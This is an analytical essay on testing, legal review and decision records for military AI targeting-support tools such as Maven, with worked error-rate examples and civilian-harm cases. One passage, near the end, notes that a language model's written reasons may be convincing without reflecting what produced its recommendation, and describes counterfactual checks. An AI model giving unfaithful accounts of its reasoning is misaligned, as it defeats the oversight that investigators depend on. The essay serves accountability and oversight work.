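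This structure suits decision support better than the American directive does, because it starts from a system's risk rather than from whether the system can fire. One weakness is that the responsible officer belongs to an organisation that may want the tool, much as the Nimrod safety case stayed with people who expected the aircraft to pass. Another is that a single risk level for a project can hide differences between uses. The launcher tool described earlier would deserve a low level when staff use it to choose where to look, but a very high one if they copy its list into a strike plan.

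In 2021, NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI. The reliability principle calls for AI systems to have explicit, well-defined uses, and for testing and assurance within those uses throughout a system's life. That comes close to an operating envelope, and it would rule out declaring a product such as Maven fit for purpose in general. But the principles don't specify an error rate or who should do the testing. NATO declared its own version of Maven fully ready in June 2026, and it could show how it applies the reliability principle by publishing the uses and conditions that the declaration covers.

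The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It expressly includes decision-support systems. Endorsing states promise to test systems rigorously within well-defined uses, train personnel in ways that reduce automation bias, and use methods and data sources that others can audit. Senior officials are supposed to oversee high-consequence uses, whether or not a weapon is involved. These promises cover much of what a commander would want from an assurance system, but they are not legally binding, and the declaration has no inspectors and no procedure for dealing with a state that ignores it.

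### Does the duty to review new weapons cover software?

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a member state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the treaty, but the Pentagon reviews the legality of new weapons under its own rules.

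Whether a decision-support system counts as a "means or method of warfare" is disputed. There is good reason to include a program that proposes targets and weapons, because it strongly influences how an army uses force. A program that translates documents or displays a map may also influence a strike, but reviewing all such software would take a state too much time. The most workable approach is probably to decide by function, with states reviewing software whose output proposes a target, a weapon or an estimate of civilian harm. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to make such reviews mandatory.

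Even if Article 36 covers the software, the reviewing lawyer decides only whether the law would prohibit the tool's use, which is not enough for an assurance case. A tool that is right only one time in ten could be lawful for pointing cameras. But the lawyer can't judge whether staff could lawfully rely on a tool to identify targets without knowing how often it mistakes civilian objects for military ones. A mandatory review could therefore force an army to run tests it would otherwise skip.

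That would work only if lawyers refused to proceed without the evidence. Hegseth's counter-drone memo gives them ten days after they receive the required information, and it exempts systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, from extensive review. Ten days could be enough to read a good test report, but not to discover that the report covers the wrong conditions and then run new trials.

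### Anthropic, the Pentagon and who judges fitness

In early 2026 the Pentagon asked Anthropic for "full, unrestricted access" to its models. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports that the company was willing to adapt its usage policies but would not allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, accepted that autonomous weapons may prove critical for national defence, but argued that today's most advanced models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them.

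The Pentagon says that it follows the law and that responsibility for using any AI tool lawfully "rests with the human operator and the chain of command", as an official told Lyngaas. On that view, a supplier should not decide which lawful missions a commander may carry out. Hegseth called Amodei an "ideological lunatic". In May 2026 Lyngaas described a "messy legal battle" between the two sides, and no final court ruling appears to have settled it since.

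The June memorandum turned the Pentagon's view into general policy. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring interprets this as an order to end contracts with companies that want to limit how the government uses their products (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026).

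The ban on unapproved changes helps assurance, because a supplier that updates a model can make earlier test results irrelevant. But the ban also prevents a supplier who discovers a dangerous fault from switching the model off or repairing it without permission. The clause would be safer if it also required suppliers to report serious faults to the government at once, and required a named official to decide within hours whether staff could keep using the model.

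Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons is that the model isn't fit for that use, while his objection to mass surveillance would stand even if the model worked perfectly. To judge fitness, each side needs what the other knows. Anthropic knows how it trained Claude and where the model fails in the company's tests, but a supplier can't show that a model is competent in a command post it has never seen. For that, it needs the Pentagon's knowledge of the targets, the data, the enemy's tricks and how much time staff have. The Pentagon needs Anthropic's knowledge because an army can't rule out weaknesses in a model it didn't build.

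Neither the supplier nor the Pentagon should decide alone whether the evidence is good enough. If suppliers could veto uses, a company's board could stop a mission halfway through a war for reasons unrelated to reliability. Amodei's statement also covers frontier models in general and gives no task, conditions or error rate, so a tester could not check it. If the Pentagon judged fitness by itself, it would have to rely on a much smaller testing office and an understaffed responsible AI division. It would be better for the supplier to disclose known faults, an independent body to test the intended use, and a military authority to accept the remaining risk in writing.

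The dispute didn't settle anything for decision support. The Congressional Research Service knows of no public evidence that the Pentagon used Claude in autonomous weapons. But the Pentagon did use Claude in Maven, which neither of the company's two exclusions prohibited. A supplier's refusal to help build autonomous weapons doesn't prevent an officer from approving a bad recommendation.

### Should the law require assurance?

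Officials who oppose new rules have a serious case. The law of war applies whatever tools a commander uses, and it already requires a reasonable belief and feasible checks. Someone who relies carelessly on software can be held responsible just as if they had relied carelessly on an informant. Detailed rules about AI could be out of date before troops learn them, and an enemy who ignores them might gain an advantage. A legal duty to test also wouldn't provide the people needed to do the testing.

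Critics reply that responsibility comes too late and falls on someone who can't produce the evidence. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions. Lyngaas notes that the law places no explicit limits on where in the kill chain armed forces may use AI. Gary Corn, the former Pentagon lawyer, told Lyngaas that users need "a confidence level" that an autonomous system will stay within the law. Commanders need the same confidence in AI recommendations, but they can't run 300 trials to get it when they have ten minutes to decide.

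The critics are right about this gap. Current law gives the people who approve a tool for a whole campaign no clear duty to test it first. An investigator can ask afterwards whether one commander acted reasonably, and a commander who received a confident recommendation and no test results may well have done so. If the tool made the same error a hundred times, it could lead to a hundred mistaken strikes with nobody clearly at fault, because each commander's decision was reasonable. The people who approved the tool could have prevented this.

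A narrow duty would meet most of the officials' objections. It could require independent testing for each stated use, a short list of the tool's limits that reaches the commander, and a named official who can refuse the tool or accept an unresolved doubt in writing. It need not set an accuracy figure or take any decision away from a commander. In an emergency, the named official could approve an untested tool for a few days. Congress could add most of this to section 1533 without waiting for a treaty, but it would also have to fund the testers.

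The duty would be hard to enforce unless someone could later find out which tool and version had contributed to a strike. Pentagon guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026 already requires teams that use AI to write or test software to record the models, versions and significant datasets involved, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The guidance also treats AI-generated code as unverified input and requires a person to approve changes to safety-critical functions. None of the public US rules described here requires a similar record when AI helps to choose a target.

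## What is lost when no one records that AI was used?

On the night of 2 February 2024, a US strike hit a parked car in al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border, and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria that night, after a drone attack killed three Americans at a base in Jordan. The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi by mistake, but says it can't tell whether AI helped choose the target.

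An army that doesn't record its use of AI can't work out how often AI-assisted strikes go wrong, or whether staff do better without the software. When a strike kills the wrong person, investigators can't trace the error, and other units may keep repeating it.

### Three statements about one strike

Later that month Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that Maven's algorithms had helped find targets for the strikes. "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats," she said. Two years later Airwars and a British newspaper asked the command about al-Rawi. A spokesperson replied that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson added that the command had "no way of knowing whether this strike is one of the 85" that Moore had described.

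Moore's statement is good evidence that AI helped find some of that night's targets. In her published remarks, she doesn't mention al-Qaim or say that AI helped with every target. The remarks also cover only the search for possible threats, so staff may have identified and approved any particular target by other means.

The lack of any sign of AI is evidence against its use only if the investigators would have noticed such signs. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and says they have not examined the technology used to choose the target. If this investigation was similar, it would have found "no indication" whether or not Maven had flagged the car. The spokesperson's other answer, that there was no way of knowing whether AI was involved, also suggests that the investigators could not rule it out.

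In The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026), Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, infers that the military keeps no record of its targeting assessments and can't trace the intelligence behind a strike. Her inference is plausible, but Central Command did not say this. Another unit may hold the records, or the spokesperson may not have had access to them. Either way, the command that had to explain the death did not connect it to the software.

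None of the three statements shows that AI caused the death. Central Command told The Independent that "no errors were found" in how analysts vetted the target or estimated civilian harm. The car may have been a lawful target and al-Rawi an unexpected passer-by. The physical cause is also uncertain. Tawfeeq reported for CNN at the time, in *‘We hold the US responsible,’ says brother of Iraqi student killed*, that the family blamed a secondary explosion after strikes on three houses where a militia stored weapons. If the family was right, investigators should ask whether planners foresaw the explosion, but if the missile was aimed at the car, they should ask why.

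Airwars describes al-Rawi as apparently the first civilian the US military has acknowledged killing in an AI-assisted strike. That is a reasonable inference from what Moore said about the night as a whole, but nobody has established that AI was used in this strike.

### What assurance loses

Without records of AI use, an army first loses the ability to calculate its error rate, which requires the number of AI-assisted strikes and the number of those that were wrong. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the US government has published neither figure and that the number of strikes Maven aided in Iraq and Syria remains classified. A secret count may therefore exist, but it would be of little use if commands could not match it to individual strikes.

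The benefits of AI are just as hard to prove. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, describes a 2021 US drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians and did not involve Maven. A member of the Maven team claimed that the victims would have lived if the military had put AI on drone video sooner. Another told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human". Both claims might be true of some tasks, but the only way to find out is to compare strikes with and without AI, so Maven's supporters have as much reason as its critics to want records of when it was used.

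Testers can also use records to detect when a system gets worse. Suppose half of an army's units use version 3.0 of a detector and half use version 3.1. Each version makes 500 recommendations, and the old version gets 10 wrong while the new one gets 30 wrong. If staff record which version they used, testers can see that the error rate rose from 2% to 6%, and the army can go back to version 3.0. Without that record, testers see only 40 errors in 1,000 recommendations and can't tell which version to withdraw.

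Correcting a known fault depends on the same information. If 140 of the 2,000 entries on a target list came from the faulty version 3.1, analysts could recheck those in 35 hours at 15 minutes each. If nobody knows where the entries came from, analysts have to recheck all 2,000, which takes 500 hours. In a busy campaign they might not do it, and the wrong entries would stay on the list.

Finally, without a record, it is hard to hold anyone responsible fairly. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose naming an accountable person for each engagement, but a name alone is not enough to judge that person's decision. An officer who ignored a clear warning deserves a different response from one whose screen never showed the warning. Al-Rawi's family received a two-line letter of condolence that did not explain how he died, and his brother says they have had no compensation.

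### How missing records hide an error rate

Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes, and investigators later establish which were wrong. Staff used AI for 600 of the strikes but recorded its use for only 300. The error rate among those 600 strikes was the same whether or not staff recorded the AI use.

| | Strikes | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Complete records** | | | |
| AI-assisted | 600 | 34 | 5.7% |
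| Not AI-assisted | 400 | 6 | 1.5% |
| **Half of AI uses unrecorded** | | | |
| Recorded as AI-assisted | 300 | 17 | 5.7% |
| All other strikes | 700 | 23 | 3.3% |

The gap between the two groups falls from 4.2 percentage points to 2.4. The software is no better than before, but 300 AI-assisted strikes and their 17 errors now count as the work of unaided staff. In general, if U is the number of unaided strikes and M the number of AI-assisted strikes that nobody recorded as such,

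apparent gap = true gap × U / (U + M)

Here the fraction is 400/700, or 57%. The apparent gap, which is smaller than the true one, is also easier to dismiss as luck. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap as large as the true one about 1 time in 1,000, and a gap as large as the apparent one about 1 time in 13.

The result can even reverse if staff are less likely to record the use of AI when a strike goes wrong. Suppose the 300 recorded strikes include only 7 of the 34 errors. AI-assisted strikes then appear to be wrong 2.3% of the time and all others 4.7%, so the software seems to halve the error rate when it almost quadruples it. Staff, or preferably the software automatically, should therefore record the use of AI before anyone knows the outcome.

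Even complete records would not prove that AI caused the extra errors. Suppose all 40 errors occurred in strikes on moving vehicles, 34 of them in 340 strikes with AI and 6 in 60 strikes without it. The error rate for moving vehicles would be 10% either way, and the overall gap would exist only because staff used AI more often for harder targets. To detect this, testers need to know the type of target, the time available and the weather so that they can compare similar strikes. Randomly assigning which strikes use AI would provide better evidence, but few commanders would accept this for live strikes.

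### Somalia before and after Maven

With so few official records, outsiders have to compare whole periods. In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept published Shabibi's analysis of US strikes in Somalia, where Maven arrived at an airbase in December 2017. The main figures appear in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a summary of the investigation:

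| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in the number of strikes. At the earlier average of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 reflect a higher average of 0.52 per strike. The change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is weak evidence that the risk changed. If the rounded figures mean 9 of 64 strikes and 32 of 153, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in four even if the risk had stayed the same.

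Software that finds targets faster would be expected to lead to more strikes, but US policy also changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and the administration loosened those rules. It also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the risk of each one. Bot Mutiny notes that the investigation acknowledges these factors and does not claim that Maven caused the rise.

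December 2017 is also a poor dividing line. According to Kraus, special operators in Somalia at first found Maven useless and disconnected it. They later learned that it could sometimes help detect people and vehicles, although more than half its detections were wrong. The "after" period therefore includes strikes in which Maven played no part, and nobody outside the military knows how many. Including them would make any danger added by AI look smaller, and even if AI added none, the effects of the looser rules would be attributed to Maven.

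The number of deaths is also disputed. In early 2020, US Africa Command maintained that its operations in Somalia over more than a decade had caused only two civilian casualties, according to The Intercept (2020). Its own internal documents listed seven reports from the first half of 2019 alone, with at least 18 people allegedly killed or wounded. The command then accepted that a strike in February 2019 had killed two more civilians, according to TRT World's *US admits to killing civilians during air strike in Somalia* (2020). The official total for the two years after Maven's arrival was then four deaths, while Airwars counted at least 79. The two totals would give an analyst very different error rates.

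The analysis shows that harm rose after Maven was introduced, but not how many people would have died without the software. If the military recorded whether AI was used in each strike, it could compare AI-assisted and unaided strikes under the same rules in the same month.

### The vehicle at Barisha

Shabibi also describes a single strike in which AI's role is much clearer. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most US surveillance was trained on the compound, but Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

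The vehicle was carrying a man named Barakat and two friends, whom he describes as farm labourers on their way home. The attack killed both friends and blew off Barakat's right arm. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. After the US broadcaster NPR investigated the strike, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results. The public learned of Maven's part in the strike only in 2026, from Manson's book.

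If this account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle. The doubtful step was inferring that the vehicle was a threat, and nothing published shows who made that inference or why. The screen may have shown only a box around a moving object, or a label that suggested an enemy. The commander may have had ten seconds or two minutes. Better training or a rule about unidentified vehicles might prevent a repeat if the screen showed only a box, but a misleading label would require a change to the software.

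Barisha also shows why counting wrong detections is not enough. The detection was correct, so it would count as a success in a test of object detection. Only a record that links the detection to the attack, and the attack to the people in the vehicle, would show that it may have contributed to two wrongful deaths.

### The Pentagon's civilian-harm data

The Pentagon had started to build a better record of how its strikes affect civilians. A 2022 action plan included a data platform where commands would report and store this information in a standard form. In May 2026 the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reported that the Army had stopped funding the platform and had missed the planned delivery date of 1 October 2025. Work on a repository of civilian-harm information had also stalled, according to a later Pentagon report described by The Intercept (2026).

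The main finding of the inspector general's report describes the platform as "on track" in February 2025, but an appendix states that user testing found it unusable, with significant problems in its data management and interfaces. "On track" may have referred to the schedule. The platform met three of its five development milestones, but a platform can do that and still not let staff enter or find the data they need.

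The inspector general also found that the Joint Staff had not set minimum standards for assessing civilian harm, such as a list of questions to be answered in every assessment. Whether AI contributed to a strike would naturally be one of those questions. The Joint Staff also had not set the level of intelligence confidence needed to identify a target. It replied that the plan had called only for common terminology.

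An earlier evaluation, from 2021, found that Central Command's reviews and reports of civilian casualties might contain errors and omissions. The Pentagon's policy chief maintains that the department complies with the law on civilian harm, and he rejected the inspector general's recommendation to draw up a plan to ensure that it does.

The inspector general was evaluating civilian-harm policy, not AI, but an error rate requires data on both civilian harm and AI use. A perfect log of AI use could show that 600 strikes were AI-assisted, but showing that 34 of them were wrong would require good data on civilian harm.

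### What a decision record should contain

A decision record is a stored account of what a system recommended, on what data, and what people then did and why. To be useful, it must let an investigator reconstruct one strike and let testers compare thousands. Here is an invented entry for a wrong strike:

| Field | Example | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Link | Recommendation 4417, which led to strike 212 | Whether AI contributed, and at which step |
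| Versions | Detector 3.1; language model and instructions of 4 May | Whether the fault affects one version or all |
| Inputs and their age | Satellite image, 5 hours old; database entry, last checked 26 months ago | Whether old data misled the software |
| Output and score | "Missile launcher", 92%, third of 40 on the list | Whether scores match results |
| Display | Label and score on the main screen; age warning on another tab | What the reviewer could see |
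| Human action and time | Analyst approved after 40 seconds without opening the image | Whether a check took place |
| Reasons | "Shape and location fit a launcher" | What the analyst relied on |
| Later outcome | Farm lorry; a separate team confirmed this from drone video | Whether the decision was right |

A single box marked "AI used" would be too crude, because it would not show whether AI found the target, ranked it, chose the weapon or only summarised the file. AI may also have helped to assess the danger to civilians. The Intercept describes a prototype AI assistant that reportedly cut the time needed for these assessments by 97% in an Army exercise. If staff use some AI in every strike, the box will always be ticked and there will be no unaided strikes to compare. Recording AI use at each step would still allow a comparison between, for example, targets that software found and targets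 that analysts found.

The record should include rejected recommendations too. In the earlier example where reviewers caught half the errors, an army that recorded only approvals would know that 5.5% of them were wrong, but not that the system was wrong 10% of the time or that its reviewers had missed half the errors. Testers should also follow up a sample of the rejections, because some rejected targets will have been real launchers.

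Testers also need to know what the software failed to flag. A list of every vehicle it ignored wouldn't be useful, but the software can record which area it searched, when, and with what images. If a launcher later turns up in that area, testers can rerun the search and see why the software missed it.

An army should record strikes with and without AI in the same system. A Lawfare article on the Minab school strike argues that the real problem was a deeply flawed process for selecting targets, not whether AI was part of it. An old database entry is just as dangerous when an analyst finds it by hand as when software does, and an army needs records of unaided decisions to judge whether the software improves on them.

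The outcome is the hardest field to complete. Staff should be able to enter "unknown", and nobody should count an unknown outcome as a success. Suppose investigators established the outcome of only 400 of 600 AI-assisted strikes and found 34 errors. The error rate is 8.5% among the strikes they checked, but for all 600 it could be from 5.7%, if none of the other 200 strikes was an error, to 39%, if all of them were. The true rate is probably much nearer the lower end, but nobody can tell how near without more checks.

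Outcomes are even harder to follow when another army fires the weapon. In 2022 the US 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to pass possible targets to Ukraine, up to 267 in one day, according to Kraus. The Americans had the recommendations, but the Ukrainians decided what to strike and were better placed to learn what they had hit. An agreement to share targets should therefore require the receiving army to report the results under the same reference number.

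### Flight recorders and intelligence labels

Aircraft flight recorders are an attractive model for decision records. They run automatically on every flight, so the crew does not have to decide which events are worth recording. Investigators can combine flight data with cockpit audio to see what the aircraft did and how the crew responded. A decision record should likewise start before anyone knows something has gone wrong, and cover both the software and the people.

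The comparison with flight recorders has limits. A missing or wrecked airliner leads to an investigation, but a commander who has struck a farm lorry may go on believing it was a launcher. People therefore need to check military records for errors even when no one has complained. A flight recorder also sits inside one aircraft, whereas a targeting decision may pass through an intelligence agency, a software company's platform and several headquarters. Each may keep its own log, and investigators can't join the logs unless the logs share a reference number and a common clock.

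Airwars reports that in 2025 Vice Admiral Whitworth, then director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said the agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. Such a label is useful because analysts see it before the decision, whereas investigators usually open a record afterwards. It could prompt an analyst to look at the original image.

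But a label that says only "AI-generated" omits the software version, the age of the data and what the analyst did next. It can also disappear when someone copies a paragraph into a target folder. Readers may stop noticing it if it appears on nearly everything, which is likely, since Whitworth also said the agency wanted to use AI "for everything, not just targeting". The label would be more useful with a reference number that stays attached to the information and links to the full record.

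### Who has time to write it all down?

Most of the record needs no typing, so keeping it would add little work for officers in a busy headquarters, who could fairly say they have no time for more forms. The software already has its version, inputs, output and score, and it can log what it displayed and when someone clicked. People need to add only a short reason. At 30 seconds each, reasons for 1,000 recommendations would take a little over eight hours, about 3% of the 250 hours needed to review the same recommendations for 15 minutes each.

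Finding out what happened after each strike is much more work. An army can limit the work by investigating every credible report of civilian harm and a random sample of all other strikes. At two hours per strike, a weekly sample of 100 would occupy five analysts full time. If they found five errors in the first week, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%. After ten weeks at five errors a week, the range would narrow to roughly 4% to 6.5%. The sample has to be random, because analysts who choose the strikes with the clearest video may leave out the places where the software performs worst.

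### Secrecy and blame

An enemy could learn from a full decision record how to hide from the software, so armies have good reason to classify it. But the need for secrecy doesn't justify keeping no record at all. If Central Command had held a secret record of the al-Qaim strike, its own investigators could have found out what part AI played, even if the spokesperson had then declined to answer. Cleared inspectors could check the records, and the government could publish totals after a delay, including the number of strikes whose outcome is unknown.

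The United States tends to keep even general information secret. Kraus reports that Project Maven has been exempt from journalists' Freedom of Information Act requests for years. In February 2026 the DoD Office of Inspector General issued an advisory on standardising the terms staff use in targeting, and no redacted version is available. Publishing what "positive identification" means would probably help an enemy much less than publishing a model's weaknesses. If the public can't see the totals or the definitions, it has to rely on the military's assurance that anyone is checking.

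Officers may also fear that a detailed record will be used to punish them. They might write vague reasons, turn down useful work to protect themselves, or move the real discussion to the phone. Civil aviation deals with this partly by making prevention, not blame, the purpose of accident investigations. An army could adopt the same rule for honest mistakes and keep separate criminal investigations for recklessness and deliberate wrongdoing. It can't promise immunity, because some strikes may be crimes.

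A good record can also protect an officer. Suppose a reviewer reported that a target file was seven years old and a superior approved the strike anyway. Without a record of that warning, the file would show only the reviewer's name. The record should also name the people who approved the software and set the pace of work. If it names only the last person to click "approve", that person will be blamed for decisions made far above them.

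### Can anyone trust the record?

Someone who has made a serious mistake may want to change the record. Software can make this easy to detect by giving each entry a digest, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text it came from. With H as the function that produces the code,

digest of entry n = H(entry n, digest of entry n − 1)

Each digest depends on the one before, so altering entry 50 changes every digest from 50 onwards. If an independent office receives a copy of the latest digest every hour, a unit can't rewrite older entries without the office finding a mismatch.

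This method can't detect entries that were false from the start or entries that were never made. To find missing entries, inspectors can compare the decision records with a separate log of weapons fired. If there were 1,000 strikes but only 940 records, 60 records are missing. Anyone who calculates an error rate should also report how many records are missing. The staff who run the strikes should not control both logs.

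Reasons written by a language model are harder to handle. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to keep models' readable reasoning, and to buy systems whose reasoning faithfully reflects how they reach an output. Keeping the text is sensible because it may reveal an obvious mistake, such as treating a school as a barracks. But a model's explanation, like its stated confidence, may be convincing without describing what produced the recommendation. The record should label such text as model-written and never substitute it for the inputs.

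Testers can partly check a model's stated reason by changing the evidence. If a model writes that it recommended a building because of an intercepted call, testers could run the same case 20 times with the call and 20 times without it. If the model recommends the building every time, the call was not necessary, though it may still have played a part, because the other evidence could have been enough without it. If the recommendation disappears whenever they remove the call, the stated reason is much more credible. Officers' written reasons can be misleading too, but nobody can have an officer repeat a decision with one piece of evidence removed and no memory of the first attempt.

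To rerun a case, investigators need the exact model, instructions and data from the day of the strike. Suppliers retire old models, and the Pentagon can replace one company's model with another's, as it set out to do with Claude in Maven. Contracts should guarantee that investigators can still run a model after it leaves service. Otherwise they may learn from the record which version recommended a strike but have no way to test it.
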